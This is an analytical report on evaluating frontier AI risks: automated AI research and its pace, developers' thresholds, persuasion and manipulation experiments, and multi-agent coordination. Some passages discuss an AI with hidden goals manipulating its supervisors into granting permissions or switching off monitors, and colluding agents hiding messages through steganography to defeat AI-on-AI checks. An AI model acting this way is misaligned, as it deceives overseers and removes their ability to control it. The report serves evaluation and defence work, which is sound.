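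Forethought gives several reasons to think automated researchers could work around a shortage of chips. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Small experiments can also sometimes replace large ones, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. With plenty of labour, researchers could check every experiment for mistakes beforehand and stop it as soon as the result was clear. Allowing for a fixed supply of chips, Forethought estimates that r is between about 0.5 and 2.

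Training time is a separate limit, because a new frontier model can take months to train. Forethought responds that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could make the next run a third as long and still use ten times as much effective computing power. Forethought thinks this limit is more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent one.

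Assuming fixed hardware is cautious, since AI companies keep buying chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. But supplies of chips and power depend on politics as well as money. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

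### Where developers set their thresholds

Companies define their thresholds by what an AI can do, by how much it speeds up progress, or by both.

| Threshold | Work the AI can do | Effect on the speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | All the tasks of a top company's main capability research teams, at similar cost | Dramatic acceleration compared with 2022–2024 |
| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | – |
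| OpenAI, Critical | The work of a superhuman research scientist | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic | – | Twice the previous rate of progress |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | All the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost | Substantial acceleration compared with historical rates |

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it is either a superhuman research scientist or speeds up AI progress to five times the 2024 rate. Testers can look for the first condition before progress accelerates, but they can observe the second only afterwards. Three months at that speed would produce as much progress as fifteen months at the 2024 rate. If a company waits for the speed-up before strengthening its safeguards, much of what it wanted to prepare for will already have happened.

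In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model reached the lower of two thresholds for AI research if it could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. The company's threshold is now a doubling of the rate of progress, and version 3.1 clarified that this means progress in AI capabilities. A model that helps engineers write twice as much code does not meet the threshold unless AI capabilities also improve twice as fast.

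These speed-ups are hard to compare directly because some cover all AI progress and others only software. Forethought suggests that companies commit to staying below a certain pace, perhaps five times the recent rate of software progress, until they have specific protections in place. If software provides half of all progress and computing power keeps growing as usual, a fivefold software speed-up would make AI as a whole improve only three times as fast. Under the same assumptions, software progress would have to triple for overall progress to reach Anthropic's doubling.

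A threshold based on the rate of progress also requires a reliable baseline. Google DeepMind does not give a number for "historical rates", and Anthropic has to separate the effect of its models from the effects of more staff and more chips. Thresholds based on the work a model can do avoid this problem, but "all the work" of a research team includes choosing which questions to study, which testers have found very hard to score.

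### What the tests measure

The early benchmarks set problems that a computer could mark, or that graders could divide into small steps. In RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, models and human experts worked on the same seven research engineering problems. The models did better when everyone had two hours, but the humans overtook them with more time. OpenAI's MLE-bench used 75 past data science competitions, and its PaperBench had models reproduce 20 published machine learning papers from scratch. All three tested whether models could carry out research on a question they were given, but not whether they could find a question worth asking.

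Models have since improved so much that these benchmarks are mostly of historical interest. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat humans on optimisation problems when the humans have 8 to 40 hours. But the models still do badly on complex debugging, which requires working out why something has gone wrong.

METR's time horizons work much like AISI's estimates for cyber puzzles. METR fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks take skilled humans longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with the horizon doubling every 89 days since 2024. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

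In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. When a model solves nearly all the tasks, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to half. METR could add longer tasks, but each one has to be timed and checked, and AI research projects often last for months. A model with a 16-hour horizon also fails half of the tasks that take people 16 hours. Most of the tasks are cleaner than ordinary research, with a clear goal and a definite way to tell whether the model has reached it.

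The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes a test on a real research problem. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. They had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. Most of that time was spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a version from March 2026, but they made only small contributions.

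*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers an explanation that fits this result. It compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but can reach only the low branches. The robot clears those branches very quickly, so from a distance the whole harvest seems to have sped up, but people on ladders still have to pick the rest. A test that starts with unoptimised code therefore overstates the model's ability, while the speedrun measures what the model can do after people have made the easy improvements.

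*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) is the most realistic test of 2026. It gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, which no model could have seen. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. This is strong evidence that good engineering is not enough for open-ended research, although two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may judge a rival attempt at their own question harshly.

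Cunningham and colleagues also mention evidence that doesn't fit so neatly into a pattern of good engineering and poor judgement. In one study, reviewers rated research ideas from AI highly compared with those from humans. Another found that models had weaknesses in both judgement and execution. Generating an idea that looks promising may be much easier than noticing, weeks into a project, that it isn't working.

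### What companies report about themselves

Developers can measure how their own researchers use AI, which no outside benchmark can do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

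OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities. The claim is also OpenAI's own assessment, and Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

Cunningham and colleagues collect several other figures, some of them from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

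| Figure | Who produced it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's technical staff estimate that Claude Mythos Preview makes them about four times as productive | Anthropic, staff survey | People may misjudge how long the work would have taken without AI |
| Technical workers estimate that AI makes them 1.4 to 2 times as productive | METR, survey | The same problem, though the respondents come from many workplaces |
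| Engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic, internal records | More code may not mean more progress |
| Mythos Preview made a better research decision than a human 64% of the time | Anthropic, internal comparison | The model did not have to choose the research question |
| The share of research computing power that OpenAI spends on running coding models grew 100-fold in six months | OpenAI, internal records | The starting share and the results of the spending |

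Staff can misjudge how much AI tools speed up their work, so survey results call for particular caution. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them, even though they believed the tools had made them faster. The models were much weaker than today's, so the result is little guide to current productivity, but it shows why a company should run experiments as well as survey its staff.

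### Is AI progress accelerating?

Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the rate of AI progress, which is consistent with the 26% figure. If the work Claude leads needed no human time, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much work. Davidson and Houlden's median assumption is that software progress rises with the square root of such a gain, because experiments also need chips. Software would then improve about 16% faster. If half of all progress comes from software, AI as a whole would improve only 8% faster.

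Even the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic estimates would not double overall progress. Software would improve twice as fast, because the square root of four is two, and overall progress would be 1.5 times the usual rate. To double overall progress, the company's researchers would have to become about nine times as productive. This rough calculation assumes that the gain applies to all research labour, but Claude may help much more with coding than with deciding what to try. A gain limited to coding would speed up progress even less.

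Cunningham and colleagues ask a different question, which is whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities:

- how much software improves when research effort grows
- how much research effort grows when models become more capable
- how much more capable models become when software improves

If the product is greater than 1, acceleration can sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Research effort and training efficiency have both roughly tripled each year in recent years, so they set the first quantity to 1. Tripling training efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort, replacing the growth that companies now get by hiring people and buying chips. That is about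 15% more research effort per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point actually raises engineers' productivity by no more than about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If productivity has quadrupled since then, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point raised it by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the gain. With METR's survey figure of 1.4 to 2 times, each point would have raised productivity by only about 2% to 4%.

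The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. With that figure, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below Anthropic's estimate. However, OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that research effort may now be growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. If efficiency has not improved faster as a result, the threshold should be higher than 15%.

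In a note published by METR (2026), two researchers who worked on the paper call the calibration "very loose". They do not think the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks is overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The effect of each point is also probably increasing. A model that completes short pieces of code saves a researcher a little time, while one that can run experiments overnight may save days.

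Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could begin and then stop. If AI makes one part of training much cheaper, the parts it can't improve soon account for most of the cost. Some parts also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, however good the AI that rewrites it. A temporary acceleration might cross a company's threshold for a few months without leading to an explosion, which is a good reason for OpenAI and Anthropic to look for sustained changes.

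Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat while benchmark scores were still rising. Kirgis and colleagues' two rejected papers fit this interpretation. But Naam relies on data that OpenAI chose to publish, just as the more optimistic estimates rely on figures from Anthropic, and neither company lets outsiders check the underlying records.

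The most useful missing number is the share of research budgets that companies spend on running AI models. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it. They also propose experiments that randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power, to find out which one limits their progress. A company that finds this too expensive could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

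## Should manipulation be on the list?

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a dangerous capability from 2023 until April 2025, when it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. The two companies had access to much the same research but reached opposite decisions, largely because they applied different criteria. The EU Code requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

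### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about the goal, offers facts and reasons, and leaves the other person free to weigh them. Manipulation deliberately gets around the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

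An AI adviser recommending an investment fund uses rational persuasion if it shows the customer the fund's fees and past returns. It manipulates a hesitant customer if it says that only a selfish parent would leave the money in a savings account. It deceives the customer if it invents the past returns.

Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google, also distinguish harm from the process of manipulation from harm caused by its outcome. The process always does some harm because it disregards the person's right to decide for themselves. The outcome is harmful only if the manipulation works and the resulting change is bad for the person. The EU's AI Act mainly addresses harmful outcomes. For instance, it prohibits subliminal techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

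These definitions don't match the dangers perfectly. A campaign could swing an election using only true facts that favour its side, which arguably wouldn't count as manipulation. An AI that frightens someone into giving up smoking would be manipulating them for their own good. A test of persuasion and a test of manipulation can therefore produce different results for the same model.

### Three ways it could cause severe harm

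The most discussed threat is mass political influence, in which a government, party or wealthy donor uses AI to hold persuasive conversations with millions of voters. Karnofsky, writing in 2024, saw a problem whether or not developers allowed political persuasion. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibited it at the time, so the main users might be people willing to break the rules or steal a model. If developers allowed it, people could more easily turn money or computing power into political power. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers would gain influence too, because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

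Criminals could also use a model to exploit individuals through scams or personal pressure. They would no longer need a person to conduct each conversation. Fraud can ruin a victim financially, but Karnofsky left it off his list because banks could adapt before total losses became catastrophic.

The third threat is an AI with goals of its own that manipulates the people who supervise it. Karnofsky's example is a model that gets an AI company's employees to help it get around safety and security protections. Such a model would need to convince only a handful of people instead of millions. The damage would depend on what the model could do without those protections.

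### Why OpenAI and Google disagreed

When OpenAI announced the change, it did not say which of its five criteria persuasion failed to meet. It planned to handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), a restriction on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. These measures mostly work after release, so they suit a harm that develops slowly enough for the company to respond. Persuasion therefore probably failed the criterion that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable.

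In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, a report for Fortune, Goldman and Kahn (2025) quote an AI safety researcher who asked to remain anonymous, one of several outside experts in the piece. He thought OpenAI's decision was reasonable because manipulation is hard to test for before release and vaguer than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

OpenAI's early persuasion tests were weak. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI rated its o1 model a "medium" risk for persuasion mainly because of how persuasive people judged its messages to be. Such judgements rarely match how much a message changes people's minds. But this is a problem with one kind of test, and researchers can instead measure people's attitudes before and after a conversation.

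Among the critics in Fortune's report, Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the decision a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at the Brookings Institution, said that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or people in authoritarian states. These are good reasons to think the risk is plausible and could be severe for some groups, but they don't show that the harm would happen too fast to remedy.

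Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology was concerned about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their models approached it. The timing fits her concern, since OpenAI's previous policy barred the release of any model above medium risk and o1 was already at medium for persuasion. But the revision that took persuasion off the list also allowed OpenAI to release higher-risk models with suitable safeguards, so keeping persuasion on the list would not necessarily have blocked a release.

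OpenAI could also have compromised by moving persuasion to its Research Categories, alongside sandbagging and nuclear weapons. Its announcement does not explain why it didn't.

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in specified high-stakes contexts, resulting in additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind evidently thought it could measure this, at least in part. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the company had developed a new set of tests that included human participants.

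Google seems to agree with OpenAI about how quickly manipulation would cause harm. In the April 2026 version of its framework, Google says that this harm would develop more slowly and that society could defend itself. Google treats this as a reason to avoid very costly security for the model's weights, whereas OpenAI seems to have treated it as a reason to stop tracking the risk. Google still recommends the same level of security for manipulation as for weapons and cyber offence.

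Google's approach keeps researchers working on the problem but commits the company to little. The framework calls the threshold exploratory and does not say how large a change in beliefs would be "substantial". The threshold also covers only misuse by people, so a model that manipulates its own supervisors would come under Google's separate rules on misaligned models.

Karnofsky included persuasion among his six tripwire capabilities in 2024. He thought researchers could measure persuasion well, but found it hard to quantify the damage from a manipulated election. His assessment is almost the reverse of the anonymous researcher's.

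### How persuasive are models?

Earlier research suggests that models persuade people mainly by giving them information. Akbulut and colleagues summarise two large 2025 studies of political persuasion. In one, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the amount of factual content in a model's replies mattered more than the model's size or whether it tailored its arguments to the person. In the other, Lin and colleagues found that chatbots persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. The evidence on tailoring is mixed, since another study found that messages written for a person's psychological profile worked better than general ones.

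Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with campaign videos. In the first experiment, 5,198 Americans recruited online watched a three-minute video of a teacher supporting lower college fees for undocumented immigrants, chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the same policy, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot moved people's views by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the teacher's video by 0.35. It made no difference whether the chatbot claimed to be human or said it was an AI. A second experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, and three policies. Again, the chatbot did no better than the videos.

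A year later, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was clearly more persuasive than expert humans. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In the first three, each person rated a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those of a control group that had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

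| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
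| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | Two further 4-hour sessions with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the topics and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap but did not close it, and the researchers could not rule out that the debaters' own improvement was due to chance.

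The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues found no advantage, since their first chatbot typically wrote 258 words in an entire conversation. Their models were also older, and their prompts emphasised listening and building rapport.

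More claims made the AI more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People's sense that the persuader had lied to them was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. An AI that sincerely tries to inform people and one that invents evidence might therefore get similar scores on this test, even though only the second deceives them.

The result also depends on the setting. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text, though a real campaign would probably let them. In a spoken conversation, an AI could not deliver 300 words almost instantly, so its advantage might be smaller. The persuaders were strangers, and people may respond differently to a friend or a doctor.

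The fourth experiment tested whether the AI could change what people did. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The AI was about three times as effective, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be between 1.5 and 11.6 pence.

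Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the policies again. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People from the fourth experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, but it is some of the best evidence on how long AI persuasion lasts.

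### Tests of manipulation itself

Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade people with information, while Akbulut and colleagues tested what happens when a model tries to manipulate them. In nine studies, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India made choices about public policy, investments or dietary supplements. One group talked with a version of Gemini 3 Pro that the researchers had told to use manipulative tactics to pursue a hidden goal. Another talked with a version with the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate. The rest read one-sided information cards.

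The researchers recorded whether people changed their minds and whether they acted on their choice, for example by signing a petition or investing part of a bonus. They also used another model to count uses of eight manipulative tactics in the conversations about policy, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the tested model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it did not.

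The instructed model used these tactics more than three times as often as the other version, but it usually had no greater effect on people. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in belief, while attempts to turn people against another group correlated with more. These correlations are only suggestive, because the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. But they are a reason not to judge how dangerous a model is by counting its manipulative tactics.

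Results also varied by subject and country. Compared with the cards, the AI was most effective on investments and least effective on health. The health cards were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain the difference, and the model's safeguards on health topics may explain some of the rest. Results from India mostly differed from those in Britain and the United States. A developer that tests only political persuasion on British volunteers would therefore learn little about financial manipulation in India.

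Simulating the human participants would make such tests much cheaper. In the July 2025 edition of their report, Liu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory had models try to change the opinion of a "voter" played by OpenAI's o4-mini. Nearly all the models succeeded more than half the time, and more capable models generally did better. This method is useful for comparing models, but o4-mini may be easier or harder to persuade than a person. Simulation can also change how the persuader behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial conversations, the model used manipulative tactics more often than it had with real people.

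### The cost of changing a mind

Karnofsky proposed measuring persuasion by its cost-effectiveness. His threshold is an AI that dramatically increases the number of people who change their view, or take some specific action, for each dollar spent. To test for it, experts in persuasion would look for the best way to use a model, and researchers would compare the cost with existing methods such as television advertising or canvassing. The basic calculation is:

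cost per person persuaded = (cost of the conversation + cost of bringing the person into it) ÷ share of people who change their minds

If a conversation costs $0.10 and changes the minds of 2% of participants, each changed mind costs $5, which would be very cheap. But if it also costs $2 to bring each person into the conversation, each changed mind costs $105. The table shows how this cost depends on the other assumptions. All the figures are illustrative except the 14%, which is the share of the AI's effect that remained in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up.

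| Assumption | Cost of the conversation | Cost of bringing each person in | Minds changed | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People join at no cost | $0.10 | $0 | 2% | $5 |
| People cost $2 each to bring in | $0.10 | $2 | 2% | $105 |
| As above, but the model is free to run | $0 | $2 | 2% | $100 |
| As above, but a $0.10 model is twice as persuasive | $0.10 | $2 | 4% | $52.50 |
| Only 14% of the original changes last | $0.10 | $2 | 0.28% | $750 |

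Once most of the money goes on finding people to talk to, a cheaper model saves little, whereas a more persuasive one persuades more people for the same recruitment cost. A test of persuasiveness is therefore useful, but only together with an estimate of what it costs to reach people.

An assumption of $2 is not too high. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost about £2.80 in pay alone. Chen and colleagues estimated the full cost of political persuasion, including exposure, at $48 to $74 per voter for a chatbot and $100 for traditional campaigning. They still concluded that chatbots posed no substantial threat at the time, because campaigns could expand their existing methods much more easily than they could get millions of people to talk with a chatbot.

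### Why reach and persistence matter

Suppose a campaign wanted to change 100,000 votes in a close election. If 2% of conversations changed a vote, it would need five million conversations. At $105 per changed vote, this would cost $10.5 million, which a wealthy group could afford. But at 14 minutes each, the conversations would also take about 1.2 million hours of voters' time. Platforms might block the campaign's accounts, many people would ignore its messages, and the other side could run a similar campaign.

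How long the effect has to last depends on the goal. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, about 57% of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues found that only 14% of the AI's effect remained after several months. The studies are too different to combine into one curve, but they suggest that a campaign could influence next month's vote much more easily than it could permanently change a country's opinions. An election result can also outlast the opinions that produced it, and this weakens the argument that slow persuasion is always easy to remedy.

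Repeated conversations might stop the effect from fading. Nobody knows whether a second or tenth conversation would add to the first, or whether people would tire of the arguments or become more resistant to them. This matters because many people already talk with the same chatbot every day.

It also means AI developers have an advantage over everyone else. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week, and some of them ask about politics. A developer that wanted to influence them would pay almost nothing to reach them, so its cost per change would be closer to the $5 in the table than the $105. The same would be true of a model that had acquired a hidden political aim. OpenAI's restrictions on campaigning and its investigations of misuse mainly target customers, so they would do little to prevent influence by a developer or its model.

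An AI that manipulates its supervisors also avoids both limits. The supervisors already read what it writes as part of their work, so reaching them takes no extra effort. The persuasion may only need to last until someone approves a request or switches off a monitor, so an effect that disappears within a week could be enough.

Current evidence does not show that mass persuasion would meet a demanding standard for severe harm, but we can infer little from it about whether an AI agent could manipulate its supervisors. That gap is the strongest reason to keep testing for manipulation. Supervisors know they are dealing with an AI, may have training and colleagues to consult, and have been told by their employer what to protect, so they may be much harder to persuade than volunteers discussing a policy they care little about. But they may also come to trust a system that is usually right.

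### What a better test would need

King (2026) warns in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in Google DeepMind's controlled studies does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. The company plans to extend its studies to audio, video, images and models that can act as agents. Those additions would make the tests more realistic, but would not by themselves show how a score relates to severe harm.

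To measure political influence, testers would need to include people who had not volunteered for a study, and record how many ignored the message or left early. They would also need to let the other side reply, because nobody argued against the AI in the experiments so far, just as nobody defended AISI's simulated networks. Several conversations over a few weeks, with a follow-up at the end, would show whether the effect builds or fades. Testers should compare the AI's effect with that of the best campaign professionals could run for the same money, including prepared text and ordinary software.

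The outcome should also matter to the people taking part. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is real behaviour, but it is weak evidence of whether someone would change their vote, hand over their savings or break a security rule. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on behaviour, so testers cannot infer one from the other.

Ethics limits how far such tests can go. Akbulut and colleagues could not justify causing participants real harm, so they used invented funds, supplements and charities, and told them the truth afterwards.

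A test of supervisors could also use a harmless substitute for a dangerous permission. People with relevant experience would oversee an AI agent in a simulated company for several weeks, with instructions never to grant it a particular permission, which would give access only to dummy files. Some of the agents would have a secret instruction to obtain the permission, and the testers would compare how often agents with and without that instruction were granted it. They could then see whether a second reviewer or a short delay before approval prevented most of the supervisors' mistakes. A low success rate would be reassuring only if the testers had tried hard to make the agent persuasive. If the rate was high, the developer would learn which approvals it should not leave to one person.

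## Is coordination among many agents a danger of its own?

Most tests for dangerous capabilities give one agent a task and record whether it succeeds. Outside a test, a company or an attacker can run thousands of copies of the same model at once, and the copies may find ways to share what they learn. There are two views of what this adds to the danger.

On the first view, coordination makes other dangers greater. A hundred agents might break into a network that one agent could not, but this is still a cyberattack, so testers can measure the difference in a cyber test. They already do this to some extent. When OpenAI's experts had Astra work on a browser, it could divide the work among up to 64 subagents, so the result included any benefit from teamwork. Testers could do the same for AI research, or for a campaign in which many agents try to persuade the same voters.

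The second view is that groups of agents cause harms that no test of a single agent would reveal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues for this view. It excludes risks that could arise in much the same way from a single system. It mainly criticises developers for building and testing AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon deal with one another in markets, transport and military planning. It calls for tests of whether dangerous capabilities, such as manipulation or getting around safeguards, appear or grow stronger when several agents interact.

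### How groups of agents fail

Hammond and colleagues describe three kinds of failure: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but choose incompatible actions. In one experiment, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Each copy followed its own rules correctly, so testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

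Conflict happens when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none, as in overfishing. The GovSim benchmark put groups of agents in charge of a shared lake, a common pasture or industrial pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. In another experiment, agents played the governments of eight countries, and all five models escalated the situation in some way, even when it began peacefully. Making each agent faithful to its own user would not prevent such conflicts, because the users may want different things.

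Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. In 2017, many German petrol stations began using software that adjusts prices automatically, and investigations found that this raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Pricing software can learn that high prices are profitable even if nobody intends it to collude. More advanced agents might also hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text, which researchers call steganography. Collusion is a particular problem for AI safety because several safety methods use one AI system to check another, and these methods fail if the two systems collude.

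Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating. But conflict and collusion may get worse, since they come from the agents' goals rather than a lack of skill.

These examples show that single-agent tests can miss real failures, but most are far too small to count as catastrophes. Hammond and colleagues deliberately chose concrete, small-scale examples. Higher petrol prices, like fraud, would not meet OpenAI's criteria because they build up slowly and regulators can respond to them. Military escalation could clearly be severe enough, but the evidence for it comes from simulations with older models.

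### Telling teamwork from extra attempts

A group of agents can succeed more often than a single agent without coordinating. Suppose that one agent has a 2% chance of breaking into a system. If 100 agents try separately, the chance that they all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%. A tester who compared the group with a single agent might credit teamwork for the difference, even though the agents never exchanged a message. A fair test of coordination compares 100 agents working together with 100 working separately on the same total budget.

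Dividing the work can help much more if a task has several steps. Suppose there are four steps, and an agent has one try at each with a 10% chance of success. Its chance of completing all four is 0.1^4, or 0.01%, so the chance that any of 100 separate agents succeeds is only about 1%. Now suppose the agents share their results and 25 of them attempt each step. The chance that at least one of the 25 completes a given step is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%, so the group has about a 74% chance of completing all four. Both approaches use a similar number of attempts. The group makes at most 100 in total, while the separate agents make about 111 on average, because most of them fail at the first step and stop.

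| Task | One agent | 100 separate agents | 100 agents sharing results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step with a 2% chance | 2% | 87% | 87% |
| Four steps with a 10% chance each | 0.01% | 1% | 74% |

This advantage depends on agents being able to use each other's results. Any agent can use a password that another has stolen, but it may get little use from another's half-formed idea for an experiment. Reading messages also uses part of the budget.

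The 87% figure assumes that the agents' failures are independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. In an extreme case, a 2% average could mean that the model always succeeds on 2 tasks in 100 and never on the others, so 100 copies would do no better than one. Testers should therefore run the separate agents rather than calculate their combined success rate. They should also try a single agent with the agents' combined budget, because an agent that works for 100 times as long can build on its earlier results.

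Testing for collusion requires another comparison, because a group can collude badly and still be dangerous.

| What testers want to know | What they should compare |
|---|---|
| Do more attempts help? | One agent and 100 separate agents |
| Does dividing the work help? | 100 separate agents and 100 that share results, on the same total budget |
| Do the agents collude? | Agents with permission to cooperate and agents with instructions to work alone |

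Group tests are expensive because running 100 agents together produces only one result. At $168 per agent, the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, one trial would cost $16,800. Distinguishing a 95% success rate from 87% would take roughly 100 trials, or about $1.7 million. Testers can save most of that by choosing tasks on which separate agents almost always fail, because a handful of trials would be enough to distinguish a 74% success rate from 1%.

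### What the Shanghai tests measure

Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested agents for collusion and also studied them in a large online community. Liu and colleagues define collusion as joint fraud, so a test based on their definition measures skill at fraud and skill at teamwork together. Testers could tell how much the teamwork contributed to a high score only if the same agents also attempted the fraud separately.

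In their study of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, Liu and colleagues used agents running on a program called OpenClaw. These agents read other agents' posts and could then change their own core configuration, the settings that guide their behaviour. The researchers examined whether these changes affected the agents' resistance to attacks from Moltbook and from outside it.

The finding that agents may not become less safe in a community concerns how the community affects each agent. It provides little evidence about what the agents could do together, because agents that each resist attacks could still cooperate to launch one.

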